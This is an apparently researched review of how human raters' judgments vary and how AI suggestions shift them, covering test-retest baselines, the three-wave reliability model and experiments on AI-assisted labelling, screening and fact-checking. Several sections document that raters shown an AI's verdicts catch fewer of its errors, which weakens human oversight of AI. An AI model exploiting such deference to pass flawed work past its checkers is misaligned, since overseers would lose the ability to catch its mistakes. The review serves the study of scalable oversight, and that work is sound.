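The first row is a change in threshold, which is how much evidence of harm the rater requires before flagging an output. Values can affect a threshold, since someone who starts to care more about missed harms should flag more doubtful cases, but so can instructions or deference. In the last row, a rater whose values have changed looks less accurate because the analyst is still judging the labels by the old standard.

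Outputs with known answers can narrow down the causes. Researchers might insert a wrong date into some answers and verify every fact in others. They can then calculate each rater's confusion matrix by counting, without assuming that raters are independent or inferring the truth from their votes. But with only 50 harmful outputs in each condition, a rise in one rater's detection rate from 80% to 90% is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 200 in each condition, the same rise is about 2.8 standard errors.

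Researchers can also separate deference from better judgment by making the AI's suggestions wrong on a random half of these outputs. Raters who have learned to spot errors should do better with either kind of suggestion, while raters who defer will do better with correct suggestions and worse with wrong ones.

Questions of taste have no answer key, but questions with known answers can help indirectly. Suppose raters judge factual outputs equally well with and without AI help and resist the AI's wrong suggestions, but start to favour candid answers where no facts are in dispute. New facts and general deference to the AI are then less likely to explain the change. The raters may still be deferring on taste, because someone who confidently rejects a wrong date may still accept an AI's opinion about tone.

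## Repeated unassisted judgments as a baseline

Questions of taste have no answer key, but researchers can still measure how often raters change their answers by having them judge the same outputs twice without AI help. If a rater answers the same question differently the second time, that is a flip, and the flip rate is the share of repeated questions with a flip.

The same raters have to score the same outputs both times. In the worked example for generalizability theory, the difference between one rater's two scores for one output had a standard deviation of 1.0. If a different rater gives the second score, this rises to 1.4, because the two raters also differ in severity and in their lasting reactions to the output. If the same rater scores a different output instead, it rises to 1.7. Either change sets the baseline too high and could hide a real effect of AI help.

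### Repeats within a session and across sessions

When a rater judges the same output twice in one sitting, any change in judgment mostly reflects momentary noise, such as wavering or a slip. If the judgments are days apart, a change also reflects differences between the two occasions and any drift in the rater's standards, knowledge or tastes.

A study that repeats questions both within a session and across sessions can separate these sources. Suppose raters flip on 16% of questions within a session and on 24% when the sessions are two days apart. The extra eight points come from occasion effects, drift or both. If the rate is still 24% when the sessions are two weeks apart, occasion effects are the more likely explanation, because they don't grow with the time between sessions. If it has risen to 30%, the raters are probably drifting. *Reliability for single item measures* describes a similar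 technique for tracking moods, which repeats some questions after a very short interval so that the mood has little time to change.

Several other things affect repeated judgments, and not always in the same way for the two kinds of repeat.

| | Within a session | Across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Raters may repeat an answer they remember, which makes the flip rate too low | Weaker, though raters may still recognize striking outputs |
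| Practice | Usually small, except in a rater's first session | Can push answers in one direction and make them steadier |
| Fatigue | The second judgment always comes later, when the rater is more tired | Roughly cancels out if outputs appear at random points in each session |
| Regression to the mean | Appears whenever analysts choose outputs because of their first scores | The same |

If raters would flip on 20% of questions when asked again, but remember and repeat a quarter of their earlier answers, the measured flip rate will be 15%. Researchers can make recall less likely by showing other outputs before repeating a question and by changing the order of the options. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, eight raters each saw three pairs of responses a second time, after at least 12 other items and with the two responses swapped. They gave the same score for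 overall similarity in 16 of the 24 repeats, for form in 18 and for meaning in 19. No score changed by more than one point on the five-point scale.

This is high consistency, yet eight changes in 24 repeats is a flip rate of 33%. Most of those flips would probably disappear if the raters had only two options, "similar" and "different", so flip rates from different scales aren't comparable. The repeats also fell within a single session, so memory may have made the raters more consistent, and the repeats provide no evidence about drift.

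Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the second time, because luck helped make them extreme. If a rater scores the same outputs twice without assistance, and both sets of scores average 4 and have a correlation of 0.6, outputs that first got a 7 will average about 5.8 the second time and those that first got a 1 will average about 2.2, even if the rater hasn't changed their mind about any of them.

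*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) contains an example of this effect. Three raters scored 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later, two of them rescored 250 of the texts. The researchers had chosen 220 of these because one rater's first score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. In the first round, correlations between pairs of raters on the 250 texts ranged from −0.24 to 0.15. In the second round, the two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.68.

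The large apparent improvement in agreement in the second round probably reflects little more than the choice of texts on which raters had disagreed, because the same two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.63 across all 1,000 texts.

Memory seems to have mattered less. Both raters recognized some of the texts but said they didn't remember their scores. One thought the surrounding texts had affected the scores. After several subjective texts in a row, this rater had started looking for signs of objectivity and perhaps scored the next texts as more objective. Showing the outputs in a new random order each time turns this effect into noise that becomes part of the baseline.

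### Choosing who gets a kidney

Some of the most detailed evidence on repeated judgments comes from studies of moral choices rather than ratings of AI outputs. Participants in these studies choose between two options, as raters do when they supply training data for a reward model.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants could attend ten sessions over two weeks and made 60 choices in each. The analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. In the second study, six comparisons appeared twice in every session. People gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed about a comparison, but 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial comparisons. Only five of the 52 never changed their answer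 to any of the six.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people's answers varied. They took longer over their unusual answers to the controversial comparisons than over their usual ones, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1. A pop-up also asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials, which suggests they rarely clicked the wrong patient by accident.

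*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with far more people. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Participants could attend five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new random order each time. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

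Participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

Keswani and colleagues used each person's answers to the comparisons that didn't repeat to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature. They counted a comparison as difficult for that person if these weights made the two patients nearly equal. For each one-unit step towards equality, in log-odds, people gave their usual answer about four percentage points less often. People who considered more features were also less consistent, as were those who took longer to decide.

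The researchers conclude that instability is not just random noise, because it is associated with how people deliberate. This is true in that the flips are not spread evenly across comparisons, but a standard model of noisy choice also predicts more flips on close calls. Suppose a person's values stay constant. If their log-odds of choosing patient A are 2, they will choose B 12% of the time, and if the log-odds are 0, they will choose B half the time. Boerstler and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that someone who is indifferent between two patients may choose differently each time while following a stable strategy.

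### Did their values change?

Choices that become less alike as more time passes between them would be better evidence of preference change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then measured how often two sessions' models agreed, beyond chance, on 10,000 random comparisons. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12, so time accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in ranked agreement.

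Much of the disagreement between models may come from fitting them to only 60 choices. Boerstler and colleagues checked this by simulating people who always followed the same simple rule. Models fitted to different sessions of this consistent behaviour agreed on only about 88% of comparisons, while models of real people agreed on 80% to 81%. More than half of the apparent instability could therefore be an artifact, although real people's rules may be easier or harder to recover than the simulated one. This error shouldn't grow with the time between sessions, so it doesn't explain the weak decline that Keswani and colleagues found.

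They also divided people into four groups, by whether they were above or below the median on each kind of stability.

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Models fitted to each session | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on the feature they considered most important |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with more complex decisions |
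| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Continued to use many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Continued to use many features, but changed their weights considerably |

The evidence for the last pattern is weaker than it looks. The researchers report a correlation of 0.74 between session number and how much these people's weights had shifted. But their measure adds up the squared changes from one session to the next, so it can never go down. It would rise steadily even for someone whose estimated weights varied at random.

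Instability also made people harder to predict. A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable in both ways than for the group that was stable in both. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 (an old, small language model) trained on everyone's choices together. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since if a person departs at random from their usual answer to a question 20% of the time, nobody can predict more than 80% of their answers to it. For the least stable group, predictions also got worse the further they were from the session used for training, and this trend was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions. The trend is harder to explain as constant noise, but a gradual loss of attention could produce it.

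Keswani and colleagues want AI developers to respect "legitimate" changes, such as those that come from reflection, and to ignore those caused by fatigue or inattention. They acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between the two. People who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired, or may have worked out what mattered to them. Those who kept weighing many features may not have settled on a view yet, or may have thought such a serious decision warranted it. The researchers conclude that choices alone don't show why someone changed, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

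Asking participants for their reasons would help, but people don't always describe their own choices accurately. At the end of the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. The mismatch between these ratings and their choices was largest in the two groups with the steadiest answers, probably because participants in those groups said that more features mattered than they used. Another approach would be to compare early and late choices within each session. If fatigue caused people to simplify, they should use more features again when they come back rested.

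The figures also may not apply to everyone. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, only about a third completed three sessions. *Estimating Test-Retest Reliability in the Presence of Self-Selection Bias and Learning/Practice Effects* describes the same problem in admissions testing, where people who choose to retake a test are usually unrepresentative of everyone who took it. People who return for several sessions may be more conscientious than those who drop out, and may therefore give more consistent answers.

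### From unusual answers to flips

Keswani and colleagues summarize their result by saying that people change their response 6% to 20% of the time. But these percentages measure departures from a person's usual answer, which isn't the same as a flip rate. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability *m*, independently each time, two askings differ when exactly one of them gets the unusual answer:

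flip rate = 2 × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 6%, the flip rate is 11%, and with *m* at 20%, it is 32%.

The difference matters because a study of AI assistance will usually compare an unassisted answer with an assisted one. If the two answers differ in 25% of cases, the AI seems to have changed some answers when the baseline is set at 20%, but there is no sign that it changed any when the correct baseline of 32% is used.

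The conversion is only approximate when *m* is an average over many people. If half the participants never depart from their usual answer and the other half do so 40% of the time, the average is 20%, but the flip rate is 24%, not the 32% that the conversion gives. The conversion can also understate the flip rate, because researchers identify the usual answer after the fact. A person who answers six times by tossing a coin will seem to depart from it only 34% of the time on average, when the true figure is 50%. Counting flips directly from the original answers is better. A person who chose A five times and B once gave different answers in five of the 15 possible pairs of askings, or 33%.

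Counting departures from a rater's usual answer also doesn't show the order of the answers. Someone who answers A, A, A, B, B, B may have changed their mind once, while someone who answers A, B, A, B, A, B is probably wavering, but both depart from their usual answer half the time. In a large study, even the first pattern can arise by chance. Six coin tosses have a one in 32 chance of giving three of one result followed by three of the other, so about nine of 300 such sequences would look like a single change of mind.

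### Using three sessions to separate error from change

Scores on a longer scale can also be correlated across sessions. Suppose raters score the same outputs in two unassisted sessions, and the correlation is 0.60. Noisy scoring alone could produce this result, but so could changes in the raters' views, and a single correlation can't distinguish between them. *On the Unreliability of Test-Retest Reliability* notes that researchers who interpret such a correlation as reliability assume perfectly stable true scores and independent errors, but rarely test either assumption.

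In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed how a third session can help. Random error weakens the correlation between any two sessions equally, however far apart they are, whereas real change accumulates. In Heise's model, each correlation between sessions is the reliability of the scores multiplied by their stability, which is the correlation that the two sets of scores would have without error. Stability from the first session to the third is the product of the two shorter stabilities. This gives three equations with three unknowns, and the solution for reliability is:

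reliability = (first-to-second correlation × second-to-third correlation) / first-to-third correlation

If the correlations are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.50, reliability is 0.36/0.50, or 0.72. Stability from the first session to the third is 0.50/0.72, or 0.69. The table keeps the first two correlations at 0.60 and varies only the third.

| First-to-third correlation | Reliability | First-to-third stability | Interpretation |
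|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | Error but no change |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.69 | Both |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.44 | Mostly change |
| 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.36 | Change but no error |

The first row is close to what Converse found in political interviews, where the first and second answers predicted the third equally well. Stability here measures only how scores vary relative to one another, so it would still be 1.00 if every score rose by a point. Analysts therefore need to compare the averages as well.

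Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, applied the method to 265 General Social Survey questions that the same Americans answered three times at two-year intervals. Median reliability was 0.92 for questions of fact but only 0.66 for attitudes. Much of what looks like attitude change, even over four years, may therefore be error.

The method depends on three main assumptions:

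- Errors in different sessions are independent.
- Reliability is the same in every session. If it isn't, the formula gives the reliability of the middle session.
- The first session's true scores affect the third's only through the second's, so a rater whose view has moved has no special tendency to go back.

Memory can violate the first assumption. If raters remember some of their scores from one session to the next but not from the first to the third, the two correlations between consecutive sessions might each rise from 0.60 to 0.65. Estimated reliability would then rise from 0.72 to 0.85 and estimated stability would fall from 0.69 to 0.59, so the scores would look more precise, and the raters' opinions less stable, than they are.

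The third assumption is harder to defend. Hout and Hastings suspect that it failed for employment during the 2008 recession, because people who had a job in 2006 and lost it by 2008 were probably more likely to be working again in 2010 than people who had no job in 2006. Raters may similarly return to their long-held tastes after an unusual week. *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) points out that the model implies correlations between sessions eventually fall to zero. With the figures above, the correlation would be 0.12 after ten intervals, which is implausibly low for raters with lasting tastes.

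*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999) found that even minor violations of this assumption can cause a large bias, and that the estimates can vary widely from sample to sample. With scores for 100 outputs, chance could easily move the first-to-third correlation from 0.50 to 0.43 or 0.57, which would change the reliability estimate from 0.72 to 0.84 or 0.63. Some of Hout and Hastings's estimates were above 1, which is impossible for a true reliability, and one was 10.0. The model also has three unknowns and only three correlations to estimate them from, which leaves no data to test it. Hout and Hastings therefore checked whether the estimated stability was close to 1 for facts that can't change, such as month of birth.

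A fourth session makes it possible to test the model formally, but a wrong model can still pass. Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976) counted the articles that 240 chemists published in each of four years (*Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*). The model fitted very well and gave the counts a reliability of about 0.64, which would mean that error made up more than a third of the variation in a simple count of articles. Adding counts from a second index for one of the years gave a reliability of about 0.94.

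Hargens and colleagues' explanation was that each chemist had a fairly stable tendency to publish, while the number of articles varied from year to year. The counts were accurate, but the method treated this real variation as error. Another model also treated the variation as error but allowed the errors in the two indexes to be strongly correlated. It fitted the data equally well, so the researchers could prefer their own explanation only because it seemed more plausible.

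The same could happen with raters. A rater may sincerely prefer a brief answer on Monday and a thorough one on Wednesday, and the three-wave method will count most of this difference as error. That is acceptable if the question is whether the rater's lasting preferences changed, but it doesn't show that the Monday score misreported what the rater thought on Monday. Repeating judgments within each session is a useful check because a view that lasts all day then counts as real. If the within-session correlation is 0.85 and the three-wave reliability is 0.72, the gap may come from views that last for a session but not until the next, though memory could also be the cause.

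### When the baseline itself moves

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) shows the risk of measuring a baseline once and treating it as a fixed property of the raters, as researchers often do. In the study, 25 people, including psychologists, teachers, parents and adolescents, looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

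On average, raters kept 65% of their technique labels. Alpha between a rater's first and second sets of labels averaged 0.44, compared with about 0.32 between different raters. The total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but raters used "Labeling" 46% more often and "Liking" 25% less often the second time. They also worked faster and felt more certain, although they found the work more demanding.

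Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that the raters had become more competent. Language models trained on the second set of labels did score slightly higher, with a similarity to the test labels of 0.536 instead of 0.521 in the best case. But the test labels came from the same raters' work in the two weeks between the rounds. If the raters had settled into new habits, their later labels would also match that work better. The researchers also held a session after the first round to answer questions and clear up technical misunderstandings, so practice may not be the only cause of the change.

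Whatever the cause, the raters changed in a consistent direction without any AI help. Practice can also change the amount of noise. Suppose new raters flip on 30% of questions, but experienced ones flip on only 20%. If the experienced raters then get an AI assistant and flip on 27%, comparing that with the early 30% baseline would hide the assistant's effect. Letting raters practise before the first measurement reduces this problem, and measuring the baseline at the same time as the assisted repeats reduces it further.

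The baseline also depends heavily on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents, which often repeat the same phrases. When a phrase recurred weeks or months later, the expert, who had no record of the earlier decisions, chose the same part of speech 99.3% of the time and attached each word to the same other word every time. The paper calls these figures an upper bound because consistency is easiest on repeated phrases. The expert was also correcting a parser's output, which may explain some of the consistency, so the result is a poor unassisted baseline even for Latin grammar.

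Raters might also use AI without telling anyone, which would make a supposedly unassisted baseline look too steady. Shvets proposes a check for this in tasks where people divide a text into segments and label them. The study's human reader changed the labels more than the segment boundaries from one run to the next, so labels as stable as the boundaries could be a sign that a model did the work. This is at most a reason to look more closely, because the study had only one human reader and three myths, and an unusually consistent person could produce the same pattern.

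## Experiments on raters shown AI suggestions

Researchers who show AI suggestions to raters seldom measure such a baseline. Most compare raters who work alone with raters who see the suggestions, and some have no unassisted group. Comparing the groups can show whether ratings moved towards the AI's and, if the questions have known answers, whether they improved.

Results from 2022 to 2024 were mixed. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. A 2024 model called CriticGPT helped people find bugs in code, but Jain and colleagues note that people working with it did no better than the model alone. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* reported that marking possible errors in advance cut raters' time per error from 71 seconds to 31 without lowering quality,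 and that raters showed little tendency to accept the marks uncritically. Later experiments show more clearly what raters do when the AI is wrong.

### Labels for conversations about vaccines

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had 410 people label excerpts from recorded conversations. The main set came from discussions in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Raters could apply any of 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism" or "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts without suggestions. Other groups of five saw GPT-4's labels in one of three formats: a list of "suggested tags", the same list described as coming from an AI, or labels already highlighted on the answer form. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with 200 excerpts from Boston conversations and with suggestions from Llama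 3.1.

The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels for the New York excerpts that raters also chose.

| Raters who had to choose the label | Unassisted | With suggestions, depending on format |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28% to 38% |

Random noise is a poor explanation for such a large shift towards the suggestions, and raters who saw Llama's labels shifted towards those labels. The AI's reputation doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because the figures were similar whether or not the list mentioned an AI. Raters hadn't stopped reading, since they failed about 12% of the comprehension questions, a rate that didn't differ significantly between conditions. But the researchers had picked easy questions, about labels on which almost everyone agreed, so the checks would catch only gross inattention.

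Several explanations remain. Raters choosing among 20 labels can easily overlook one that fits, and the suggestions may just have reminded them of it. They may also have deferred to the suggestions when unsure, or started to interpret the labels as GPT-4 did. Schroeder and colleagues raise this last possibility for "health education and support", which GPT-4 applied very differently from the unassisted raters. The excerpts have no answer key, so the experiment can't show whether the assisted labels were better or worse.

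The shift matters most when researchers use the labels to grade the AI. They often do this with an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of unassisted raters and 0.79 against those of raters who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, and only the human labels used to grade it had changed. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. GPT-4's score rose on every label but one, "discussion of post-pandemic future", where it was 0.81 against either group.

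A public health department could also draw different conclusions about what persuades people from labels made with and without AI suggestions. Majorities of unassisted raters applied "basing decisions on data" to only four of the 200 conversation excerpts, making it the rarest motive for vaccination decisions. With GPT-4's suggestions, majorities applied it to 19, and it tied for second most common.

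Each person worked in only one condition, so these are differences between groups. The experiment also had no second unassisted group to show how much two sets of five raters would differ even under the same condition. This omission matters little for the overall move towards GPT-4, but a count as small as four could easily have been somewhat different with other raters.

### Recommendations with and without reasons

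*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, studied a task where taste could matter more. MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises, needed to screen proposals for a competition on fair access to health care. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community screeners, mostly students, passed or failed proposals from a set of 48. They worked without recommendations, with pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, or with those recommendations and written reasons for them. Each person worked in two of the three conditions, in random order, and about 21 people judged each proposal in each condition.

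All screeners, including those in the "human-only" condition, could open an AI-written summary of the proposal. The experiment therefore compares screening with and without an AI verdict.

Screeners passed 68% of proposals when they saw no recommendations, 62% when they saw GPT-4's recommendations, and 57% when they also saw its reasons. GPT-4 recommended passing only 42%. The effect of the reasons depended on why GPT-4 had rejected a proposal. Some criteria were fairly objective, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage, while others were subjective, such as whether the proposal was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time.

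| GPT-4's recommendation | Passed without it | Passed with recommendation only | Passed with recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 76% | 56% | 45% |

Giving reasons made no clear difference to the first two rows. On subjective criteria, it lowered the pass rate by a further 11 or 12 points, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The overall effects were similar for experts and community screeners, so knowing the field did not obviously reduce the AI's influence.

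If the screeners were learning something from the reasons, they should have chosen better proposals. In a supplementary analysis, Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with quality ratings from outside judges. Screeners who saw only recommendations selected higher-quality proposals than either the human-only group or the group that also saw reasons. This suggests that the recommendations contained useful information, and that the reasons persuaded people without helping them choose. The outside judges' ratings are also opinions, so they are weaker evidence than an answer key.

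Another reason the screeners became stricter was the passing threshold the researchers chose, which they call somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4 gave each proposal a percentage for each criterion, and the researchers counted anything below 75% as a failure because the organizers wanted to reject more than half of the entries. Screeners moved towards GPT-4's recommendations whether it recommended passing or failing a proposal, so a lower threshold would probably have made them more lenient.

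### Who accepts a wrong suggestion?

An experimenter who controls the suggestions can make some of them wrong on purpose. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,784 online participants, who checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure above it that supposedly came from an AI, such as a company's emissions for 2020, and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written all the figures themselves and had expert answers for every table.

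The researchers randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, whether participants had to correct any figure they rejected, and which half of the participants could win a bonus for accuracy. They then measured performance on the remaining seven tables, four of which came with wrong suggestions.

The quality of the first three suggestions had no detectable effect on later answers, which is surprising if people form lasting first impressions of an AI. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have judged each table on its own, or may have arrived with opinions about AI that three examples couldn't change. A third possibility is that many didn't notice the early errors. The bonus also had no meaningful effect.

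Participants who had to supply the correct figure accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher as a result, at 68% against 66%, although the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. The extra work seems to have made them less willing to reject a figure without changing their ability to spot errors.

About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI at least a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. People aged 18 to 34 missed more errors than older participants, and people who spent less time on the task also missed more. The researchers didn't assign attitudes, ages or working speeds, so these are only associations.

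The kind of error mattered more than any of these factors. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the rules about what counts as a valid figure. The experiment shows which assisted raters accept wrong suggestions and when. It had no unassisted group, as the researchers acknowledge, so it can't show whether the suggestions made raters less accurate. The 31% doesn't necessarily reflect blind trust in the AI, because people working alone might have misapplied the same rules just as often.

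### The same accuracy with fewer corrections

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions with reference answers. The questions included whether an AI had lied, whether a robot's plan was dangerous, and which of two replies a person had preferred in a conversation about their feelings. One group of raters worked without assistance. A second group saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order and with a short argument for each. A third group used a Gemini model that divided the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about.

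Overall accuracy, by majority vote of three raters, barely changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Claude's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's breakdown. But accuracy changed a lot, in opposite directions, on the questions the AI model gets right when it answers alone and on those it gets wrong.

| | AI right: change in raters' accuracy | AI wrong: raters' accuracy without help | AI wrong: raters' accuracy with help |
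|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's candidate answers | +7.3 points | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini's breakdown | +11.5 points | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The gains and losses nearly cancel. Claude was right on 65.3% of questions, so a 7.3-point gain on those adds 4.8 points to overall accuracy, while a 16.1-point loss on the rest subtracts 5.6. The share of questions on which raters corrected Claude fell from 12.7% to about 7%.

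Offering alternatives didn't prevent this. When Claude preferred a wrong answer but also offered the right one, raters who picked one of its candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying and 16% of the time on questions about preferred replies. They couldn't see which answer Claude ranked first, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. Claude may have argued better for its preferred answer, or raters may have found the wrong answers plausible for the same reasons Claude did.

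Results varied greatly between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently, but Claude's candidates lowered accuracy by 26 points on a set of factual questions. Claude had no access to web search for those questions, and nobody recorded whether raters searched for themselves. One plausible explanation is that raters working alone looked up the answers, while raters shown three candidates did not.

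Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies in the summer of 2026, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. This is less of a problem for the main finding than for the overall averages. A less able group should have done worse whether the AI was right or wrong, but the assisted groups did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

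Processing errors can also create false effects, as two did in this study before the researchers found and corrected them. First, some older ratings had no condition recorded, and the software counted them as unassisted. On one set of questions, this gave the unassisted group about seven votes per question, compared with about three for the assisted groups. Larger panels vote more accurately, so the extra votes reversed the apparent effect of assistance. Second, on another set, the software discarded 26% of unassisted answers because of their formatting but almost none from the group with Gemini's help. This accounted for most of the Gemini group's apparent advantage.

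### Evidence without a verdict

The strongest evidence that assistance can correct raters comes from the fact-checking experiments of Jain and colleagues. After a first wave of unassisted ratings, they divided their raters into ten separate groups, nine with different forms of help and one with none. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence in its verdict and was right only 60.5% of the time, so a rater who copied it would have done worse than one who worked alone.

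Unassisted raters judged 67.3% of these sentences correctly, and raters who saw only the AI's search results and selected quotations judged 73.3% correctly. The raters who saw this evidence did better than unassisted raters on sentences where the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse where it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). They never saw the verdict, so deference to it can't explain the improvement, and the natural explanation is that the evidence gave them new facts.

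When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy rose to about 86% on the sentences the AI had judged correctly but fell significantly below the unassisted level on those it had got wrong. Overall, these raters did no better than people working alone. Showing raters an argument for each verdict avoided the harm but brought no benefit. Raters may have ignored the arguments.

The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. The drop in accuracy when raters saw reasoning and verdicts for wrong answers had a p-value below 0.001, while the overall improvement from search results and quotations had a p-value of 0.023. Nine forms of help were tested, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low by luck is about 19%. In a later wave, after the pool of raters had gained practice, quotations no longer improved accuracy measurably,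 and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores reduced it. Practice may have taught raters to find the same evidence themselves, or the original benefit may have been smaller than it looked.

### The same raters before and after

These experiments all compare different people, or the same people on different outputs. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) instead followed each person's judgment of the same question. They gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 questions, each with two possible answers, about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants gave a probability for each answer, revised their probabilities after seeing GPT-4's answer, and revised them again after about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to research.

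The participants' probabilities for the correct answer rose on average by enough to turn 50% into 76%. They ended with the correct answer 74% of the time, or 73% with the research suggestions. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so they would have done as well by copying its answers and skipping the research. For questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

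Research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. That may be right, but a fair-minded person could show the same pattern. If research usually exposes wrong answers, finding no contradiction is a good reason to become more confident, though it will sometimes mislead. Participants did distinguish somewhat between right and wrong answers, moving less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong.

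Both groups saw GPT-4's answer. A group that did the research without seeing it would help to separate these explanations. The experiment shows that individuals changed their judgments, but not how much research alone would have changed them.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' 2022 chat experiment. On its factual questions, people whose final answers were right had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those whose final answers were wrong, and accuracy was highest when people hadn't consulted the model. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody detects a model error. The pattern is suggestive at best, because harder questions probably also led to longer conversations.

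### Bias or correction?

The experiments have different gaps.

| Experiment | Unassisted group | Same rater, same output, before and after | Known answers | Deliberately wrong suggestions | Later unassisted session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Lane and colleagues | Yes, with AI summaries | No | No, but outside judges rated quality | No | For some screeners, within the same session |
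| Beck and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes, perhaps not random | No | Yes | No | No |
| Jain and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Only in the version with opposing arguments | No |
| Recchia and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

These experiments support both the view that AI assistance biases raters and the view that it corrects them, often in the same data. Raters who see an AI's verdict tend to move towards it, which corrects them if it is right and misleads them if it is wrong. The net effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. With the gains and losses that Shi and colleagues measured for Claude's candidate answers, the AI would have to be right about 69% of the time to leave raters' accuracy unchanged. Claude was right slightly less often than that, so their accuracy fell slightly. A model that was right more often than that would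 have raised it, if the gains and losses stayed the same.

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Current models make fewer mistakes, so following them would reduce accuracy less on average. But developers who ask people to check an AI's work want them to catch the mistakes that remain, and displayed verdicts did the most harm when the AI was wrong. By that standard, the evidence that assistance biases raters is considerably stronger than the evidence that it improves their own judgment. The evidence for bias comes from several tasks and several kinds of suggestion, whereas the best evidence for improvement comes from one form of help in one experiment, and the benefit didn't last once raters had practised. However, the outside judges preferred the proposals chosen with GPT-4's bare recommendations, which suggests that even a verdict without evidence can help people choose.

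None of these experiments shows that anyone's preferences changed. Questions with known answers mostly test what raters believe. Raters' values can have more influence on the conversation labels and the competition proposals, but neither experiment tested whether the shift lasted after the suggestions were removed.

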